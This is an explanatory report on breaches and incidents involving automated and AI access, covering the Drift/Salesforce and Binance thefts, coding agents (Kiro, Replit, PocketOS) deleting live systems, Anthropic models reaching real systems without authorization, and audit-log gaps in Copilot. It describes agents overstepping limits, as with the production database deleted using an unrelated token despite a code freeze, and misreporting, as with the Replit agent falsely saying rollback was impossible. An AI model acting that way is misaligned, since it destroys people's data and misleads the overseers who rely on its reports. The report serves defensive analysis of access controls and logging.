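Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, described its own losses in *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025). The attacker entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days learning how Cloudflare organized its support cases and what limits Salesforce placed on requests. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August. It found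 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Okta, which sells login systems, reported in September 2025 that someone had tried to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce system. The attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This check required no human approval, and Okta did not need to know that the token was stolen. It depended only on where the request came from, which the original vetting of Drift could not have shown.

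On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, which cut off the attackers at every customer at once. Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace, and Salesloft took the product offline in early September. The companies revoked the tokens quickly once they knew about the theft, but by then the attackers had been exporting data for twelve days.

### The Binance theft, 2026

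Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied any role. An exchange keeps customers' coins in digital wallets, and moving coins out of one requires a signature made with a secret called a private key. Some coins are in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly.

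*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) covers Binance's report of 3 November, which describes the hackers' long preparation for the theft. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September another employee, whom the report calls Engineer B, ran malicious code on a work computer as an "assignment" for a fake job interview. Binance's security software did not detect the code.

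On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it took control of the computers of two wallet engineers, A and C. On A's computer they found a token that let anyone holding it deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later, working from C's computer with A's credentials, they deployed a container and ran the script that started the theft.

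The attackers apparently never had the private keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft began, says that access to a service container let them submit unauthorized withdrawals, and that the company had found no evidence of a key leak. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* that they used an internal signing service for the first transfers, which it had the authority to sign. International Business Times reported in *Binance Saw the Largest Crypto Heist Ever* (2026) that co-CEO Richard Teng said the process was more complex than using one engineer's permissions.

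Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, but the published accounts do not explain what the tool was allowed to do or how the attackers used it to reach the other two computers. If the attackers misled the model into acting for them, the tool was a confused deputy. If they used only its connections, any internal program with the same access would have worked equally well. The difference matters for AI security, but in either case Binance's systems let the tool access the wallet engineers' computers.

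The check a human would have faced is also less clear here than in the other breaches. Ordinarily, an employee who wanted to control a colleague's computer would need the colleague's login or an administrator's help. Many companies also require a second engineer to approve a change to a sensitive system, but none of the reports on the breach mentions such an approval for the container. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a person familiar with the incident told Reuters that only a limited number of engineers had direct access to wallets. This limit offered little protection once the attackers could work from those engineers' computers.

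Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets sent the attackers 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and other wallets sent smaller coins. An internal alert about large transfers prompted an investigation but did not stop the theft. By Greig's account, the first transactions took almost $400 million, and $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after the alert. Well over 90 percent of the final loss came after the first wave. Like Knight Capital's monitoring tool, the alert informed people who then had to work out how to stop the system.

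Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through, apparently because the attackers had used 50 more transactions to obtain authorizations that the suspension did not cancel. The company had to invent procedures for revoking these authorizations while the theft went on. The last unauthorized transfer came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

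Afterwards Binance rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls. It also cancelled the credentials involved, tightened the risk controls on its wallet services and expanded its automatic detection of unusual behaviour. In late November, co-CEO Yi He said Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push and would now give employees only the information they needed for their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). The company had followed a zero trust framework since a breach in 2019, so it had relaxed an existing policy against this kind of access.

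InternetUA's *Binance пов'язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), citing Yahoo Finance, reports that Yi He went further, saying that overly broad access granted during the introduction of internal AI tools might be connected to the theft. The article notes that investigators had not yet established the final technical cause, so her explanation remains a plausible suspicion.

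### Narrower rights, shorter-lived tokens and per-action checks

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, doubts that the Binance theft was mainly about AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI tool. The rest was a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. He mainly advises running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. This would have kept the interview assignment away from Engineer B's work computer.

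Segal is right about the methods. In the earlier breaches, attackers did not need a language model to do damage through Microsoft's test application or Drift's connection to Salesforce, and attackers have long stolen credentials from people too. But two items on his list, the reused credentials and the broad deployment permission, are failures in how companies trust automated access, and they would matter just as much if Binance had never used AI.

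These attacks also suggest a remedy other than checking every action, which is to give automated accounts less access. At Microsoft, a check that only compared each request with the application's role would have accepted every request, because the role covered every mailbox. Removing the test application's rights would have blocked that route. Drift's customers could have limited what the chat agent could read. If the agent had had no access to support cases, the attackers could not have searched them for passwords, even with valid tokens.

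Shorter-lived tokens would have helped in some cases. The Binance attackers reached Engineer A's computer on 20 October and used the stolen credentials on 29 October. If they copied the deployment token on the first day and it expired after an hour, the copy would have been useless by the 29th. But an attacker who still controls the computer can wait for the next token. Drift has a similar problem, because a service that runs unattended must be able to renew its access, and a thief who steals the means of renewal can do the same. Expiry works best when renewal requires something the thief doesn't have, such as a key locked inside a particular machine or a connection from an approved address.

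Both remedies have drawbacks. Someone has to find out what access each application needs, and a company that cuts too much will break things that people rely on. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work. The same is probably true of AI tools for developers, which become more useful the more systems they can reach. That seems to be why Binance loosened its permissions.

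Even with narrow rights, a wallet service must be able to send coins, and a support tool must be able to read support cases. Checking each action by these accounts is useful when the check covers more than the account's role, such as where the request came from, how much the account has already moved and whether the destination is new. Cloudflare's attacker exported more in three minutes than any support employee would read in a year. If Binance's signing service had capped total hourly withdrawals, it could have held back later transfers while people investigated the first ones.

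Such a cap would sometimes delay an honest customer's large withdrawal, and it would not have limited any transfers the attackers could make without the signing service. An exchange would have to apply it to every way of moving coins out of a wallet, including permissions that let another address move them later.

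## Coding agents that acted with their operators' permissions

Coding agents write and change software, usually on a programmer's computer or in the cloud account where a company runs its services, and they act with whatever permissions are available there. They have destroyed data and interrupted services with no outsider involved, unlike the breaches at Microsoft, Drift's customers and Binance, in which outsiders used trusted software against the companies that had approved it. In three cases between July 2025 and April 2026, a coding agent deleted something that a business was using. Each time, the system accepted the agent's permissions as valid, and the company that ran the system later made it stricter.

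### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025, it was interrupted in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an AI tool had caused the interruption. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the newspaper's account, engineers had allowed Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

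An environment is the set of servers, settings and data that a service runs on. Engineers commonly fix a test environment by deleting and rebuilding it, which is often quicker than finding the fault. If customers are using the environment, they lose the service until the new one works.

The newspaper also reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon normally required a second person to approve such changes, but these engineers did not need that approval. The newspaper described another incident involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

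Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon also stressed that the event was small, saying that it had affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it.

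Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute is therefore largely about which part of the company the event affected, and Amazon did not explain in its reply what the tool did.

The two sides agree that the engineer was using an AI tool, that the December interruption followed, and that the engineer's role had overly broad permissions. Both also say that AWS later introduced mandatory peer review for production access. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and does not dispute the "delete and recreate" detail or the missing second approval.

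### An access-control fault or an AI fault

Amazon's distinction may be a fair defence of Kiro, but it also supports having checks beyond permissions. If the misconfigured role was the whole problem, then AWS was relying on that role to keep Kiro from deleting a live system, and nobody had noticed that it was wrong. Amazon could have simply corrected the role, but it also required a review by another person, which makes sense only if a valid role isn't always enough.

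Amazon's account weakens the claim that AI agents need special rules. If a script or a tired engineer could have done the same thing, the check should apply to every deletion, whoever or whatever requests it, much as Rule 15c3-5 covers every order. Ordinary automation can do more damage than Kiro did. Engadget notes that a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, and that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

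A later incident in Amazon's retail business supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that the company's systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. Because the engineer made the mistake, a check that applied only to agents would have missed it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report on an internal note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

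Even if any tool could have caused the interruption, as Amazon says, a company also has to care how often such interruptions happen. A role with too many permissions does no harm until someone uses the extra ones. An engineer may have permission to delete a live system for years without considering it, while an agent looking for a way to finish a task may try anything its permissions allow.

The number of tasks matters too. Suppose one task in 10,000 ends in a destructive mistake that a correct role would have blocked. An engineer who does 10 tasks a day would cause one such mistake about every 1,000 working days. If her agents did 500 tasks a day with the same error rate, they would cause one every 20 days on average. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no rates. Even at an equal rate per task, heavy use of agents could cause more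 mistakes in total, and Amazon's management had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget.

The idea that Kiro is an extension of the operator is a version of the argument that the principal has already passed the checks. Taken literally, it does not support an exemption. If Kiro's actions count as the engineer's own, they need a second approval, as hers do. According to the newspaper, Amazon gave Kiro her permissions without that requirement.

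Amazon could instead treat Kiro as a separate party and let the engineer act as its reviewer. That would satisfy a two-person rule in a sense, but only if she examined the change before Kiro made it. The AWS employee complained that engineers had let the agent work without intervening. One review was missing whether or not Amazon counts Kiro as a separate party. Sharing permissions also makes it harder to tell from a log whether the engineer or the agent acted.

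The Stack observed that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer under its new peer review rule, or whether the rule applies to an agent's access. It is also unclear whether the peer approves each change or approves a role for a period, as in the Azure example. An agent given a role for a period could still delete an environment during that time. A peer who had to review each change would have seen "delete and recreate" before it happened, and so would the engineer if Kiro's default permission prompts had been on.

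### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit is an online platform where users describe the software they want and the agent writes and runs it. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway. By SaaStr's count, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr says it had repeatedly told the agent to leave the code alone, eleven times in capital letters.

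The agent could delete the data because Replit gave it direct access to the production database while it was developing the app. There was only one database for both testing and live use. SaaStr admits this had never occurred to its team. A command that would have been harmless on a test copy therefore ran on the real records.

SaaStr describes no confirmation step before the deletion. At the time, Replit also had no mode in which the agent could discuss plans without being able to carry them out. Lemkin could tell the agent to stop, but he had no setting that would make the platform block changes. According to SaaStr, enforcing a real freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture".

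Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described the rollback feature and explained that it also reversed database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation. Replit's saved checkpoints had survived the agent's actions, so the main threat to the recovery was that Lemkin might believe the agent's account of what was lost.

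Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". Within days Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases and, by default, confining the agent to the development one. This puts into practice the argument for restricting the agent's environment. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, which SaaStr welcomed but doubted would enforce a freeze.

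The Stack was sceptical. It thought "production" was a grand word for a hastily built pet project, and noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't judge how clear his instructions were when the agent deleted the data. The facts about access are not in doubt, because Masad confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and that Replit had backups.

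### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

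PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could do far more. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token was "account scoped", so it gave access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited and were all "effectively root", meaning they gave full administrative power. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

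Crane and Abdelwahab are partly talking about different limits. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list restrict where a token works, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that users authorize through OAuth. A token for the whole PocketOS project could presumably still have deleted its volumes, but one confined to staging might have prevented the loss.

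Railway's software did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion. If a person deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the person could undo the deletion during that time. The API erased a volume immediately and permanently when a program sent the same command. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out their commands. Exempting software from the delay suited fixed scripts, but Cursor's agent used the same route for a deletion that nobody had planned.

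Crane wrote his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the database, which Tom's Hardware also reports. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups, but Abdelwahab does not specify which copy it used. The company now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

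The delay addresses the objection that checks slow agents down, because the agent can carry on without waiting for approval while the owner has two days to notice a mistake. It would not have prevented the immediate disruption to PocketOS's customers, though a quick undo would have shortened it. It also cannot help with irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or exposing private records.

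Crane asked for something stricter, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, making the user type the volume's name, would protect a person from a careless click, but it doesn't meet his requirement because an agent can look up the name and type it. His other suggestions, such as a message to the owner's phone, would work as long as the agent could not read those messages.

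Abdelwahab argues that agents need such protection more than people do. A person knows why they are running a command, he says, while an agent relies on an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that agents tend to keep going after a mistake instead of stopping to ask for help, as a person would. He offers no data for these generalizations, and Railway has an interest in sharing the blame with Cursor, but they do fit the PocketOS case, where the agent deleted storage to solve a login problem. He goes too far in claiming that an agent using Railway's newer connection cannot "go rogue" because it has only a fixed set of tools. Fixed tools limit what an agent can do, but it may still use a permitted tool on the wrong system.

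The case also exposes a weakness in the argument that an agent needs less supervision in a tightly restricted environment. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, so the company might well have considered close supervision unnecessary. But the agent could read a file holding a token that also worked in production, so the staging environment did not confine it. To know what an agent can reach, a company has to count every credential the agent can find, including those it never meant the agent to use.

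### Authority for a task and authority for each step

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and the instructions did not state which systems were in scope. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, noted in its written reasoning that its target was a real website. It continued because the site was reachable and belonged to a company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. When Anthropic later replayed the run and asked the model whether it was authorized to access the system, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had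 no authorization. In other replays, a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model acted against the site from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic called the behaviour reckless but found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own that summer.

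The test organizers had authorized an exercise, and the model acted as if that permission covered a company that had never agreed to take part. The PocketOS deletion involved the same error but no hacking. Crane's company had authorized work in staging, and Railway's software let anyone with the token delete volumes. Together, these permissions made the deletion possible, but no one had authorized deleting production data.

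The Cost Explorer case is less clear. The engineers had asked Kiro to change the system, and rebuilding an environment is one way to do that. A reviewer could have asked them beforehand whether they agreed to rebuilding it on a live service.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents rules. Crane mentions his own project rules and Cursor's system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor places before a user's request. One rule forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule did not cover deleting a Railway volume, because that is not a command in Git, a program for tracking versions of code. Anyone who writes such rules has to foresee the particular harm or trust the model to apply the rule's purpose to cases it does not name.

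When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed this rule among those it had violated, and Crane published the answer as a confession. The answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without reliable access to the cause. Anthropic found in its own replays that its models' answers about their conduct changed with the wording of the question. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence for the same reason.

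Crane's claim that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" is better supported. An instruction is text that makes some actions less likely, while a limit set in the database, the token or the API blocks an action whatever text the model has processed. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction. To enforce it, Replit would have had to switch the agent's database account to read-only, so that a command to delete records returned an error. The agent might then have reported the error or looked for another way to delete the records, and its success would have depended on what other credentials it could find.

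Anthropic measured how quickly an instruction can lose its effect. In replays of the incident involving another model, Claude Mythos 5, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the latest thing in its context, but in only 40 percent after the model had taken three more turns. With no reminder, it never stopped. The replays began from points where the model was already close to a harmful action, so the figures do not describe ordinary coding work. They do suggest that removing the permission works better than repeating a warning eleven times over a long project.

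Even a very effective instruction can fail if an agent tests it often enough. Suppose a rule prevents a harmful action 99 percent of the time, and an agent reaches a point where it might take that action 100 times in a year. If the occasions are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or nearly two in three. A read-only account does not wear down in this way.

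Enforced limits fail for other reasons. Someone had misconfigured Amazon's role, and Railway's token granted permissions too broad to be a useful limit. But an administrator can find such mistakes by reading the list of permissions before an agent runs, whereas nobody can read a prompt and be sure what a model will do with it. Anthropic said it believed its own incidents would not have occurred if it had isolated the tests from the internet as intended. It also said its models should behave well when other protections fail, which is the case for keeping instructions even where there are hard limits.

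Software can't enforce some instructions. It can refuse every deletion in production, but it can't easily recognize a deletion that would be a sensible repair. If a company forbids all deletions, its engineers will have to do some work by hand. If it allows them, it has to rely on the agent's judgement or a reviewer's, and on backups that the agent can't reach. Businesses still fail to keep such backups. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, erasing months of work.

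## Logs that do not show what an agent did

Logging is the hardest check to object to, because it does not delay the agent's work. But a log is useful only if it includes every action and identifies who took it. Logs of AI agents can omit some actions and fail to identify who took others, even at companies that believe they are recording everything.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarize a company's documents for an employee. When the employee opens a document directly, Microsoft's audit log records the access. When Copilot reads the document for the employee, the log should record an interaction with Copilot and list the file. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without leaving that record.

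In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman explains that he found the flaw by chance, when he was testing a product that relied on the log and noticed that the entries were unreliable. Whether the log identified the file depended on how the user asked for the answer, so a user could cause the gap deliberately or by accident. Korman calls the resulting log empty, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains more precisely that the entry lacked the file's name.

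Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. On 2 August the company told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros ran a test, and this time the log listed the files.

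Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to give the flaw a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because customers did not have to install anything. That reasoning applies to the fix but not to the old logs, because a customer who did not know about the gap would go on trusting entries from before August.

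Copilot can open only the files that the signed-in user has permission to see, so the gap removed evidence of access without giving anyone new access. Some accounts overstate the flaw, including OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents that refers to unauthorized access. According to the entry, nobody had reported direct harm, but this is weak reassurance because the missing records might have revealed it.

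That evidence matters most when people already have wide access. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competing company. She may have been allowed to open each file, so an investigator would check whether she had opened an unusual number in her last weeks. If she had used Copilot, the investigator might have found nothing and concluded that she took nothing. Many hospital staff need access to patients' files, and the hospital relies on the log to find out when someone has read a neighbour's file out of curiosity. Korman points out that organizations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may rely on Microsoft's log to meet some of the law's requirements.

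Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August and September 2025 the log omitted some changes to an agent's settings. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the record of its conversations and published the new version. An anonymous outsider could then have extracted the agent's data, leaving no record of the changes or the conversations. Microsoft fixed the logging by October, but in November Datadog found that the log again omitted changes to the login and conversation-record settings in some tests. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

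### Impersonation and delegation

Even a complete log can mislead an investigator about who acted. Suppose Ana, an administrator, lets a cleanup agent use her own credential, and the agent deletes a customer database. The log entry might look like this:

```
09:14:07  user=ana@example.com  action=delete  object=customer-db
```

The entry would be identical if Ana had deleted the database by hand. If the agent has its own identity and acts on her behalf, the system can record both:

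```
09:14:07  user=ana@example.com  actor=cleanup-agent  action=delete  object=customer-db
```

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an internet standard for trading one token for another. It calls the first arrangement impersonation and the second delegation. Under impersonation, the agent is "indistinguishable" from Ana to any service that receives the token. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is representing her.

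With only the first entry, Ana can't show that the agent made the mistake, and if she made it herself, she can blame the agent. Her company also can't count the agent's errors separately from hers, so it can't build the track record that might justify giving the agent more freedom. If the company cancels their shared credential to stop the agent, it also locks Ana out.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its security staff, warns that people often share their own credentials with agents, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. The post describes this as especially serious for payments and health information, where an organization must be able to prove who carried out a transaction. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, linked to the person or system operating it. That is harder when customers bring their own agents, because a shop or bank may not be able to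 tell a customer's agent from the customer.

### How a token identifies the agent

To obtain a token for delegation under RFC 8693, the agent sends an authorization server two tokens, one representing Ana and one representing itself. The server checks both. Ana's token may include a "may_act" field that lists who can act for her. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token, which it can restrict to one service and a short period. One example token in the standard expires after 60 seconds. If the agent sends only Ana's token, the server can issue a token for impersonation but not for delegation.

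The new token identifies Ana as the subject, "sub", and the agent in a field called "act", short for actor. Without the fields for its issuer, recipient and expiry, it would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
}
```

Now suppose Ana gives the job to a planning agent, which passes the deletion to the cleanup agent. The server can put one "act" field inside the other:

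```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. If a service copies these fields into its log, an investigator can trace the whole route from Ana to the deletion.

Under the standard, the inner field is only a record of earlier agents. When a service decides whether to allow the request, it must ignore those agents and consider only the current agent and the token's main fields. If the planning agent had no permission to delete databases, the service receiving this token could not refuse the request for that reason. The authorization server could have refused to issue the token, but the standard leaves that policy to whoever runs the server.

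A demonstration by the software company Red Hat is stricter. Its policy engine allows only what every party in the chain has permission to do. In the demonstration, a user named Bob can read finance and administration documents, and an agent can read finance and engineering documents. When Bob uses the agent, it can read only finance documents and public ones. Of the five test documents, Bob can open three himself but only two through the agent.

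Red Hat says its tokens follow RFC 8693, but its samples put the agent in "sub" and the user in "act", the reverse of the standard. An investigator who read such a token by the standard's rules would conclude that the user was acting for the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposed standard, points out that existing standards give no consistent way to classify an actor by type. A log might therefore identify an actor without showing whether it is an AI agent or a fixed script.

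RFC 8693 also does not ensure that the chain of actors survives several exchanges. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or validating them. They propose six ways to do so, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Many systems have no such chain. An article published by O'Reilly observes that when three agents share one automated account, all their actions look the same in the logs.

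Even a perfect chain would show only that the agent had authority from Ana, not that she wanted the database deleted. If an outsider had used prompt injection to mislead the planning agent, the token could look the same. To find the cause, an investigator would also need to know what task Ana set and what the agents read before they acted.

### How many companies can trace their agents

A survey published in October 2026 suggests that companies are giving agents more authority than they can track. The security company Illumio sponsored the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Of the respondents, 70% said their organizations now let AI handle some decisions and actions that a person had to approve a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took (Zorz,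 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

The 70% of organizations that have removed some human approvals may still require others. For example, a company could let AI close routine support requests but require a signature for every payment. Similarly, the 51% that cannot fully audit their agents may have logs that cover most actions. If every organization answered both questions, between 21% (70 + 51 − 100) and 51% of them belong to both groups.

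Respondents were also judging their own companies, and their answers depended heavily on the question. When asked more generally whether their companies could see how AI systems access data, 84% said yes. Illumio sells products that limit how far an intruder or faulty program can spread through a network, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

A second survey, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, asked about actual failures. In *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that 40% of organizations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did, rising to 46% in finance. The survey also found that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest, but the 53% figure points to a specific cause. These engineers are using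 impersonation, which leaves log entries like the first one for Ana's database.

### The case against logging everything

Storing logs costs money and reading them takes time, though the cost of storage depends mostly on what a company puts in them. If an agent makes 5,000 calls an hour, day and night, and each entry takes up one kilobyte, a year of entries comes to about 44 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. If the company also kept a copy of a one-megabyte document for each call, it would need about 44 terabytes. Some vendors also charge for logging. Microsoft logs Copilot automatically but bills by use for logs of other companies' AI applications, and it keeps those logs for 180 days. A company that discovered a problem seven months after it began would no longer have the earliest entries.

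Privacy is a more serious objection to detailed logs. An agent that handles a company's email or a hospital's files reads information about many people who never chose to deal with it, and a detailed log copies that information. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that exposing sensitive Copilot data in a general log open to administrators would be a major privacy violation. Splunk sells software for analysing logs, so it has little reason to exaggerate this risk.

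Splunk adds that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could search the logs for company secrets. NIST's staff note that keys and tokens often end up unprotected in logs. The Drift attackers searched stolen support cases for such credentials, and they could have searched logs that contained them in the same way.

Fuller logs can also create legal risks for a company. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot consulted certain files, the other side in a lawsuit may demand to see those files. The company's worry is understandable, but the same records might help someone it had harmed.

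These reasons justify limiting what a log contains, but not leaving out the agent's actions. An entry can omit the diagnosis and still show that an agent opened a particular patient's file at 10:32 for a particular doctor. Microsoft Copilot's audit records list the files it used, while separate compliance records in the user's mailbox contain the conversation. A company can restrict access to the conversations more tightly and delete them sooner, unless the law requires it to keep them.

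Some private information will remain, since the name of a file or clinic can reveal a great deal. Jones and colleagues advise putting only necessary data in a token and suggest that a pseudonym may sometimes be enough. A hospital could keep the list that matches pseudonyms to patients in a separate system and open it only for an investigation.

None of this requires the agent to wait, because the system can write the entry after the action. Datadog Security Labs allowed 24 hours for Microsoft's entries to appear before concluding that they were missing. But a late entry cannot stop the action it records, and work continues normally if the logging fails. For the most dangerous actions, a company could accept a short delay and have the enforcement point block the action until it has stored the entry. For the rest, it can test the log as Korman and Datadog did, by performing a known action and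 then looking for it in the log. Cloudflare's design for checking agents includes an activity log, which a customer could test in the same way.

### Why an agent's own account is not enough

Replit's agent and Anthropic's models gave unreliable accounts of their own conduct. A company that tries to save effort by asking an agent to summarize what it did may therefore get an unreliable summary.

An attacker could also control the summary. If a hidden instruction in an email can make an agent send out a confidential file, it can also make the agent omit that file from its report. The Copilot gap was a milder form of this weakness. The log was separate from Copilot's answer, but whether it listed the file depended on how the user asked for the answer. This suggests that the log entry was based partly on the answer, not only on which files the software had opened.

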